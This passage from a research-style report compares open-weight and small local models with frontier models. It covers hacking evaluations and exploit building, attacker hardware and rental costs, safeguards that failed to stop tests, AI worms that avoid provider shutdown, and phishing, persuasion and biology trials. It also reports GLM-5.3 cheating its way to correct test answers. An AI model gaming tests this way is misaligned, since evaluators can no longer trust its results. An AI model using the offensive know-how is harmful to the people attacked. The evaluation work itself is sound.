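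| 300 on the Progress Index | a model from June 2026 or earlier | Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini (December 2026) | at least 5.8 months |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, using the same statistical approach as Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the May 2026 edition, the 35B Qwen model scored 144.9 and o3 scored 147.3. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about two weeks before o3, scored 144.6 in a separate Epoch AI analysis, so the true lag could be slightly longer.

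The calculated lag depends on using the first closed model to reach the score. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship from August 2025, scored 144.7, and measuring from its release would give a lag of less than seven months.

The ten-month figure is approximate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the Qwen model's score runs from 141 to 151, and the frontier has recently taken about nine months to rise by that much. Some, but not all, of the error affects every model alike and cancels out in a comparison. Epoch AI tested a version running on Alibaba's servers, and a copy compressed to 4 bits for a home computer may do slightly worse.

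For December 2026, the available scores give only a minimum lag of 177 days. The leading small models scored 300 on the Progress Index that month. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, reports that a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 323 by 9 June.

The frontier must have passed 300 before that. It rose by around 14 points in the 84 days between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. At the same pace, it would have passed 300 in late January, which would make the lag about ten months. This estimate extrapolates from only two models, so it is much less certain than the minimum lag of almost six months.

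Both of December's leading small models suit a laptop with 32 GB of memory, so on this index such a laptop is no further behind the frontier than an expensive gaming GPU.

Phones are further behind. Qwen3.5 9B, which Alibaba had released by March 2026, scored 79% on GPQA Diamond in Artificial Analysis's phone tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first frontier model in Epoch AI's table to reach 79%, in February 2025, so the lag is about a year. The lag for practical use is longer, because the tests allowed answers that could take a phone 18 to 27 minutes to write.

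The lag also varies by ability. Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning on the Intelligence Index about eight months after GPT-5's release, but it was still far behind on factual recall. A model of its size may never close that gap without looking things up.

### Why open-weight models of any size have a shorter lag

News reports often quote lags of three or four months because they compare the frontier with the best open-weight model of any size. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its May 2026 update found an average of four months since the start of the year. In December, Raschka found that the highest-scoring open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier.

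Those three figures come from different methods, so they don't show that the lag rose and then fell. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up when the remaining difference could be due to chance. For example, it treats DeepSeek-V2 as having matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, though DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. In the May study, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

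Raschka compares the scores directly, but for a single day. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind the frontier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93.

The choice of when to measure the lag can change the result a lot. Suppose a new open-weight model comes out every four months, and each is three months behind the frontier at release. The lag then grows from three months to seven before the next release brings it back to three. Measuring only on release days gives a lag of three months, while averaging over every day gives five.

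The lag for open-weight models of any size is a better guide to what someone can run on rented servers than at home. Amazon Ergo, the leading American model in Raschka's comparison, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, but it has about 1.1 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer.

Epoch AI's May 2026 index shows both delays on one scale. OpenAI's o3 scored about 145 in April 2025. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, matched it 3.3 months later, in July. The 35B Qwen model, which fits on a gaming card or a laptop, took another 7.1 months. In this case, most of the ten-month delay came between the large open model and the small one.

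The lag for large open-weight models has also varied widely over time. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page that tracks the Intelligence Index, puts it between 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI found that the lag briefly fell to zero in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and returned when o1-mini came out.

Such swings make trend lines unreliable. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the recent trend in the Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

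All these figures probably understate the real lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, perhaps because open-weight developers work harder on public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the true frontier may be further ahead than public models show. The lag also differs by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for hacking than Epoch AI's average for general ability.

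### How fast models are shrinking

Researchers can also fix a score and track the size of the smallest model that reaches it over time. Puri, at the research organisation RAND, did this using scores for over 5,000 open-weight models on a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Each model's score was its average on six tests, covering skills such as following instructions, mathematics and science. The highest average was 52%.

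For each date, Puri took all the models that had passed a given average score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes, meaning that a quarter were that size or smaller. For an average of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year. Puri saw similar trends on each of the six tests.

The 25th percentile is more robust than the size of the smallest successful model, because one model that had trained on the test questions would barely affect it. But it can fall even when no smaller model has succeeded. Suppose eight models have passed the mark, one with 7B parameters and seven with 70B. The 25th percentile is 70B. Then users submit eight modified copies of the 7B model, which all pass. Nine of the sixteen models now have 7B parameters, so the 25th percentile drops tenfold to 7B, even though a 7B model had already passed at the start.

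This is a serious concern for a leaderboard where the same popular model can appear in many modified versions. Part of the tenfold fall may reflect a change in what people submitted. The paper also dates from January 2026, but Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so Puri's "past year" is mostly 2024.

Puri dated each model by when its developer first uploaded a configuration file. These dates matched the public announcements for the Llama, Mistral and Phi-2 models. If a developer later replaced a model's weights with better ones in the same place, this method would date the better score too early, but Puri expects this to be rare.

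Xiao, Cai and colleagues proposed a similar trend in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's density as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

The effective number is how many parameters a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same score. A 4B model that does as well as an 8B reference model has a density of 2. They estimated that the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every three months, which would be sixteenfold in a year. Puri's tenfold fall in size is close to this, equivalent to density doubling every 3.6 months. Both estimates can be inflated by models tuned to the tests, which look denser than they are.

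Newer scores suggest that the trend continued, at least on general tests. Qwen3-235B is 6.7 times the size of the 35B Qwen model that matched it seven months later. A doubling every three months would predict a ratio of about 5 over that time, and Puri's rate would predict about 4. This is only one pair of models, but they come from the same developer and Epoch AI scored them on the same index.

Other pairs show how much the answer depends on the test. In January 2025, a 32B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. By August, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61% with about an eighth of the parameters. But on MMLU-Pro, which tests much broader knowledge, the 32B model scored 74% and Hunyuan 4B only 52%, so the GPQA result doesn't mean that all of the larger model's abilities now fitted in an eighth of the memory. Factual recall at a fixed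 size has barely improved, so the densing law can't hold for everything a model does.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag measures time, but it doesn't show how much better the frontier is. The difference in ability, or gap, also depends on how fast the frontier is moving:

gap in points ≈ lag in years × frontier's gain in points per year

If the frontier speeds up and small models stay ten months behind, they must be improving faster too, but the gap in capability still grows. Similarly, two cars that pass the same signpost a minute apart are one kilometre apart at 60 km/h and two kilometres apart at 120 km/h.

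Frontier progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025. The date of the change is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, but the speedup itself is fairly well supported. Epoch AI links it to the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

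More recent scores suggest that the pace has increased further. The best score in the May 2026 data was 159, for a model from April, and by late 2026 the best score was 173, a rise of at least 22 points a year. The 35B Qwen model's score stayed between 144 and 145 over the same period, so a change in the index's scale doesn't explain the rise. The table applies the formula to all three speeds.

| Period | Frontier's gain per year | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with a 10-month lag |
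|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8.3 points | 2.8 points | 6.9 points |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 points | 5.2 points | 12.9 points |
| April to late 2026 | 22 points | 7.3 points | 18.3 points |

With a constant ten-month lag, the gap between home computers and the frontier would have grown from about 7 points to nearly 20. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart.

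Scores from early 2026 fit the formula well. When the 35B Qwen model came out in February, it was 11.7 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading closed model released six days earlier. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the period since September 2024, a lag of 10.3 months predicts a gap of 12 points. The formula also helps check the figures for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points in early 2026, which corresponds to almost seven months at the same rate. That is closer to its stricter estimate of six months than to the four months in its headline.

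The length of task that a model can finish gives a more concrete picture. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated that open-weight models of any size are 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models double the length of task they can handle every 5.5 months, so:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

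When an open-weight model can complete a task that takes one working day, a closed model can complete one that takes almost two. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio between the two task lengths would rise to 2.8. But Mozilla also estimates that task length is doubling faster for open-weight models than for closed ones, every 3.9 months. If that continued, both the lag and the ratio would shrink.

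The lag matters for predicting when a particular ability, such as writing a working attack program, will reach home computers. The gap matters more when attackers run small local models and defenders use the best closed ones. A growing gap gives those defenders a larger advantage, but it doesn't help people who have no frontier model defending their computers.

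## Hacking tests of downloadable models, and which of them run at home

Several groups have measured how well models can hack, and most of their estimates put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Those open-weight models need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, but a smaller one, GLM-5.3-Flash, can run on a desktop computer that costs about $10,000.

### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

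For its July 2026 study, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw, working out what an unfamiliar program does, or breaking weak encryption. It sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

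AISI also tested models on longer attacks against simulated company networks. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
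| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | none (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | over 7 months |

In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had narrowed to 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2 matched the closed models at all four levels of difficulty, but the expert level had only eight tasks, so each one was worth 12.5 points.

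The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At their developers' prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on short tasks that both always solved. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but more attempts help little if the model gets stuck in the same place every time.

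AISI's simulated networks were easier targets than a well-defended company's, because they had no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

### Why the gap was wider on the long attack

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the network attack and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from the results whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A single difficult step seems the more likely cause, because a model that made a few more mistakes at every step would probably have fallen behind gradually, but ten runs on one network are not enough to settle the question.

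The difference between four and seven months may also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 about three months before Opus 4.6, so falling just short of Opus 4.6 may add three months to an open-weight model's measured lag. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few networks.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a later test on three new networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, though neither completed the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October and its weights followed in November, so AISI concludes that the gap between closed and open-weight models has broadly held.

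Other groups' estimates for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, fall in the same range. In October, Barry found that the model's score on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability matched those of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the lag at about four months, according to the Russian security news report *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (Antipov, 2026). CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off, and some of the strongest are available only to selected users. GLM-5.3 is therefore less far behind the closed models as ordinary customers can use them, and may not be behind at all on tasks that those models refuse.

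### GLM-5.3 and working exploits

An exploit is a program or file that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner never intended, such as reading private files. Building one is usually much harder than finding the flaw. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated exploits without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that GLM-5.3 can also do this. Antipov reports the main results.

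| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) | about zero |
| Full control of a program's execution, in open-source projects | 4% of runs | 6% of runs | none on 100 tasks |

If the attempts were independent, the difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be due to chance. The change from GLM-5.2 is much clearer. GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 in AISI's short tasks, and neither could build a full exploit in Anthropic's tests. A lag measured in months can therefore fail to show when a model gains a new ability.

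GLM-5.3 gained this ability without becoming larger. Antipov says Z.ai kept the same base model and trained it further, with new practice environments and longer tasks. Its hacking skill rose faster than the company expected. A computer that could run GLM-5.2 in June could therefore run a model far better at hacking by the end of August.

In a less controlled trial, an Anthropic researcher asked GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser. Within a day, it had found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer.

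Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones. Its comparison also uses a closed model from April. Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show GLM-5.3 well behind the newer Claude Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, at 54.4% to 78.0%. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead, at 84.5% to 83.8%, on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from its description.

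Z.ai's 54.4% and Anthropic's 12% come from the same benchmark, but Z.ai's figure includes partial credit for unfinished exploits, while Anthropic's counts only complete ones. Reproducing a known flaw is also much easier than discovering a useful one. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the CyberGym researchers had to sort through 759 crashes by hand to confirm nine new flaws. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but break its instructions in other tests, so a correct final answer doesn't always prove that a model has the skill being tested.

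### Turning Firefox's fixes into attacks

Epoch AI tried a task closer to what a real attacker might want. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so a security fix appears in the source code before users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, the fix can reveal the flaw to anyone who studies it.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking or downloading anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The time limit was 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

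The $1,000 excludes setup costs. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the target. A first-time attacker would face some of these costs, though probably not all, since a criminal needs one working attack rather than a careful study of six.

The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate flaw that nobody had reported, which they combined with a published fix. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI disclosed it, which should make similar attacks harder. Attempts on Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on those as well. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

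In an earlier experiment by Anthropic, the closed model Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, a lower success rate than GLM-5.3's. But Anthropic counted individual patches, whereas GLM-5.3 needed only one successful route into each version of the browser, so the figures don't show that GLM-5.3 is better.

### The hardware behind the headlines

Headlines about these tests leave out the hardware the models need, as in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

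The table gives the memory each model needs at 4.5 bits per parameter, excluding memory for the conversation. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 uses the same base model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion parameters for GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | RTX 5090 cards needed | Price of the cards, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753B | 424 GB | 14 | $92,000 |
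| GLM-5.3 | 753B | 424 GB | 14 | $92,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320B | 180 GB | 6 | $40,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, for comparison | 27B | 15 GB | 1 | $6,600 |

A single Mac with 512 GB of memory, like the two that ran Kimi K2 Thinking, can hold GLM-5.3 at this level of compression. If GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters per token, as the earlier GLM-5.1 does, the Mac's memory bandwidth of about 819 GB per second would limit it to 36 tokens per second. So GLM-5.3 can run at home, but very few people own a machine that can run it.

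### What is known about models of 40B or fewer

The AISI and Epoch AI experiments described above didn't include a model small enough to run on one gaming card. Cisco's test of how well models find flawed files gives some idea of how models that small compare with larger ones. Gemma 4 31B scored just over half as much as GLM-5.2, though the specialised Antares-1B beat both.

But a model that can find a flawed file may still be unable to build an exploit. GLM-5.2 came fairly close to the best closed model on Cisco's test, yet produced almost no full exploits in Anthropic's. An ordinary 31B model that scores half as high is unlikely to do better. Phone-class models are weaker still, since they rarely finish tasks with dozens of steps.

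Qwen3.8-27B is harder to judge. In August it scored within one point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which mostly measures skills other than hacking. If it were also about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2, one gaming card could run a model that matches Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks. But small models often do worse on specialised work than their overall scores suggest, so testers need to measure its hacking ability directly.

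Developers might also be able to give a small model the kind of training that improved GLM-5.3, perhaps after distillation from GLM-5.3, whose weights are public.

The number of parameters needed for a given score on general tests has halved about every 3 to 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40B model small enough for one gaming card would match the 320B GLM-5.3-Flash after three halvings, or 9 to 11 months after Flash's release, in the middle of 2027. Matching GLM-5.3 would take 13 to 15 months, until autumn 2027. These rough estimates assume that the number of parameters needed for hacking falls as fast as the number needed for general tests. It may fall more slowly, because hacking relies on detailed knowledge of particular software and small models recall facts poorly.

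### Does dangerous hacking ability already run on consumer machines?

The programmer jyn (2026) published *we have a year to fix security everywhere* on 4 September 2026, a week after the release of GLM-5.3-Flash. The post argues that $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware can run the model day and night, that modified copies will help with almost anything, and that the model needs very little human involvement to attack real systems.

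The hardware part of the argument is mostly right. A Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory starts at around $9,500 and has about 76 GB free after loading the 180 GB model. The post's figure of 30 to 45 tokens per second was a prediction, since Apple had not yet released that Mac. The other example is a test on a $6,000 NVIDIA machine, which reached around 20 tokens per second. According to the link, the machine is a DGX Spark, which has 128 GB of memory. One Spark could hold the model only at less than 3.2 bits per parameter, and reasoning models start to lose accuracy at around 3 bits.

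The evidence about ability was much weaker. At the time, jyn had no security scores for GLM-5.3-Flash and assumed it would do about as well as the full GLM-5.3, or slightly worse. jyn also calls Flash very close to the best AI models, but in the post's own ExploitBench figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 100% and the full GLM-5.3 scores 54.4%.

Anthropic's tests later that month provided some of the missing evidence. According to Antipov, a researcher gave Flash information about two known Chrome flaws, and the model combined them into a reliable attack. The model worked for eight hours with about 20 minutes of human attention, and the computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This is a serious ability for a model that fits on a desktop. But it was a single demonstration, a security researcher chose the flaws, and users who had installed the fixes would be safe from the attack. It doesn't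 show that a beginner could rely on the model to break into computers over the internet.

A home computer would also work more slowly than Z.ai's servers, and speed limits what an agent can achieve. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, could complete half of the hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. Rerunning its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens raised the task length to 10.5 hours. A machine that writes 20 tokens per second would need almost six days to write 10 million, but many of an agent's tokens are text that it reads, which is faster to process. If the model wrote only a tenth of the tokens, the writing would take 14 hours.

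So the claim holds for people with about $10,000 to spend and enough knowledge to direct the model, but there is no comparable evidence for an ordinary laptop or gaming PC. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had seen no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights were released. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker used.

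### Owning the hardware or renting it

Most attackers can rent a machine that runs these models instead of owning one. Anthropic estimated that one computing job in its GLM-5.3 study took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost about $4,400, or $2 per GPU-hour. If that is the price of a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, a server with eight of them would cost $16 an hour and have 640 GB, enough for GLM-5.3. Renting it for 48 hours, the longest that Epoch AI allowed for a Firefox attack, would cost $768.

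| Model | Rented cards | Rent per hour | Hardware to own | Rental time for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | $16 | 14 RTX 5090 cards, $92,000 | 8 months nonstop |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 | $6 | 256 GB Mac Studio, $9,500 | 66 days nonstop |

Paying Z.ai per token can be cheaper still. The price of the Mac would cover about 465 jobs like the eight-hour Chrome one. Buying makes financial sense only if the machine will be busy for months, and even then a rented server would be faster and could handle many requests at once.

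Renting leaves records and gives the provider a chance to step in, but in Epoch AI's experiment no provider, including Z.ai, refused a request, and no safeguard was triggered. Ament and colleagues say that their activity looked much like a real attacker's. An attacker who needs only one exploit may finish before anyone looks at the account.

Owning the hardware matters more to someone who plans to attack for months, expects investigators to search a provider's records, or can't open an account because of sanctions. It also keeps stolen files and plans away from outside companies. Defenders value the same privacy. The security company Aikido built a local flaw-finding model from GLM-5.3 so customers could check their code without sending it to an outside service. But a local model doesn't hide the attack itself, because the attacker's traffic still crosses the internet to reach the victim.

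Running a model locally matters most when attack software has to work without any outside service. An AI worm spreads between computers and uses a model to choose its next step. If it relied on a rented model, the provider could stop it by closing the account. To avoid this, the worm would have to run a model on the computers it infects, most of which have far less memory than a 256 GB Mac.

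## Trials with people and cost estimates: persuasion, fraud and biology

Researchers have to test a model's messages on people to find out whether it can persuade or deceive them. In these trials, small models have written political messages about as persuasive as those from much larger models, and phishing emails that about 10% of recipients clicked on. The main biology trial used only large hosted models. The computing for a fraud or propaganda campaign can cost a few dollars, but an attacker also needs accounts, a way to reach people and a way to collect money.

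### Political messages and model size

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) measured how a model's size affects the persuasiveness of the short messages it writes. PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

In spring 2024, researchers asked 25,982 American adults for their opinion on one of ten policy issues, such as veterans' healthcare. Some first read a 150- to 250-word message written by one of 24 language models or by a human researcher, while a control group read nothing. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between readers and the control group, in percentage points. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same short instruction-following training for all the open-weight models they trained.

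A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect of size followed a logarithm:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(larger size ÷ smaller size)

Each doubling of the parameter count adds about 0.9 points, so going from 1B to 2B parameters helps as much as going from 150B to 300B. Qwen1.5-7B, which would fit on a phone after quantization, was not significantly less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, the best closed models of the time. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

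"Not significantly less" is a weaker claim than "equally". If the closed models had 300B parameters, as the study assumed, the formula predicts that they would beat a typical 7B model by 4.7 points. Qwen1.5-7B did better than the formula predicts for its size, but the estimates for single models are imprecise. It is safest to conclude that a good 7B model in 2024 could achieve most of a frontier model's effect.

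The researchers also looked at why larger models did better. They could reliably predict the persuasive effect from whether the model completed the task, which meant writing coherent text that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they accounted for this, size no longer made a significant difference. Message length, reading difficulty, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict the effect. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar result from another study, in which a 7B model was worse than larger ones at changing its persuasive language on request. Small models have become much better at following instructions since then, so this disadvantage has probably shrunk.

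### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can also answer a person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and over a third of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

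The researchers tried two ways of making Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, more persuasive. Training it on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. They also had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and had another model choose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached almost 12 points.

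The successful system in the experiment was only partly local. Fine-tuning the small model itself did little, and a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations, chose the small model's replies. This supports a narrower claim than Hackenburg's statement, quoted by the University of Oxford (2025), that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". Someone could train an open-weight model to choose the replies instead of GPT-4o, but would need a similar collection of conversations in which people reported their opinions before and after.

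Poor factual recall may be less of a handicap in persuasion than in other work. The most effective instruction was to give many facts and evidence, but the claims did not have to be true. In one experiment, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the 8B Llama model. Telling a larger Llama model to make up information did not significantly change how persuasive it was. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

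Hackenburg and colleagues consider people's attention the most important practical limit. They paid their participants, and it is unclear how many people would otherwise choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

### Phishing with hosted models

A phishing email tries to get the reader to open a harmful link or give away a password. Spear phishing adapts the email to one person, for example by mentioning their work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing by language models on 101 people, mostly students or others connected with universities. GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. Both are large closed models, and their safeguards did not prevent the experiment.

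| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by a human expert | 54% |
| Written entirely by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people, so the 54% for AI emails has a margin of error of roughly 19 points. The participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", which probably made them more likely to click. The human expert wrote one email for the whole group, whereas the AI wrote a different one for each person. The result therefore shows that AI can match a good general email, but not how it compares with a human writing to each person individually.

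The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same 101 participants and click rates, so it is not a second trial.

In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated emails that GPT-4o had written using four levels of information about them. With each extra level, the odds that workers said they would open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. But personal details that were wrong, vague or out of place made people suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would do with a real inbox.

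### Phishing with small local models

The best evidence on small models comes from a much larger trial at a German university. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) included 7,741 employees. The researchers used local models for the personalised emails to model an attacker who wanted to avoid cloud services.

Given only an email address, the system searched the web for it and downloaded the first five pages. Llama 3.2 3B picked out the text about the person, and a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 turned it into a profile. Phi-4, another 14B model, chose a suitable false sender, and a fine-tuned copy of Phi-4 wrote the email. At 4.5 bits per parameter, a 14B model takes up about 8 GB, so any of these models would fit on an ordinary gaming card.

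Without further training, the small models often wrote badly structured or unsuitable emails, so the researchers fine-tuned Phi-4 on fictitious examples from GPT-4o. They only had to do this once, and the finished system ran without GPT-4o.

The table gives click rates as a share of delivered emails. The system could personalise an email only if it found public information about the recipient, so the table lists recipients for whom it found information separately from those for whom it didn't.

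| Email | Recipients with public information | Recipients without |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by local models | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | – |
| Personalised by a human researcher | 24.2% (24 of 99) | – |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 3.2% (47 of 1,471) |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.9% (14 of 283) | 4.0% (65 of 1,635) |

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but they compare the personalised emails with all the generic ones, most of which went to people without public information. Among people with public information, 5.9% clicked on a generic email, so personalisation raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8, which is still a clear effect. The two generic emails did about equally well overall, so AI had no clear advantage at writing one email for everybody, but it helped by making personalisation cheap.

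The people the system found the most information about clicked least, at 6.3%, barely above the 5.5% rate for similar people who were sent a generic email. When given long profiles, the models tended to paraphrase and stray from the details that would have made the email convincing. A better model might not have this problem. In a small informal test, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models.

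The human researcher spent seven minutes on each email and got more than twice as many clicks as the local models. The local system took about 45 seconds per email on one data-centre card. Processing all 4,010 people with public information took 50 hours and cost about $120 for searches and computing, or 3 cents per person. That is only a cent less than Heiding and colleagues paid for hosted models, so the main benefit of local models here is secrecy.

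The university made the attack harder by training its employees regularly and warning them that a phishing exercise was coming. It also made the attack easier by setting its spam filter to let the emails through, though this may not have mattered much, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. The trial counted only clicks, and someone who clicks may still refuse to enter a password.

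### A biology trial with novices

Laboratory work differs because a person has to carry out the advice by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters switched off, though none of these was a small local model.

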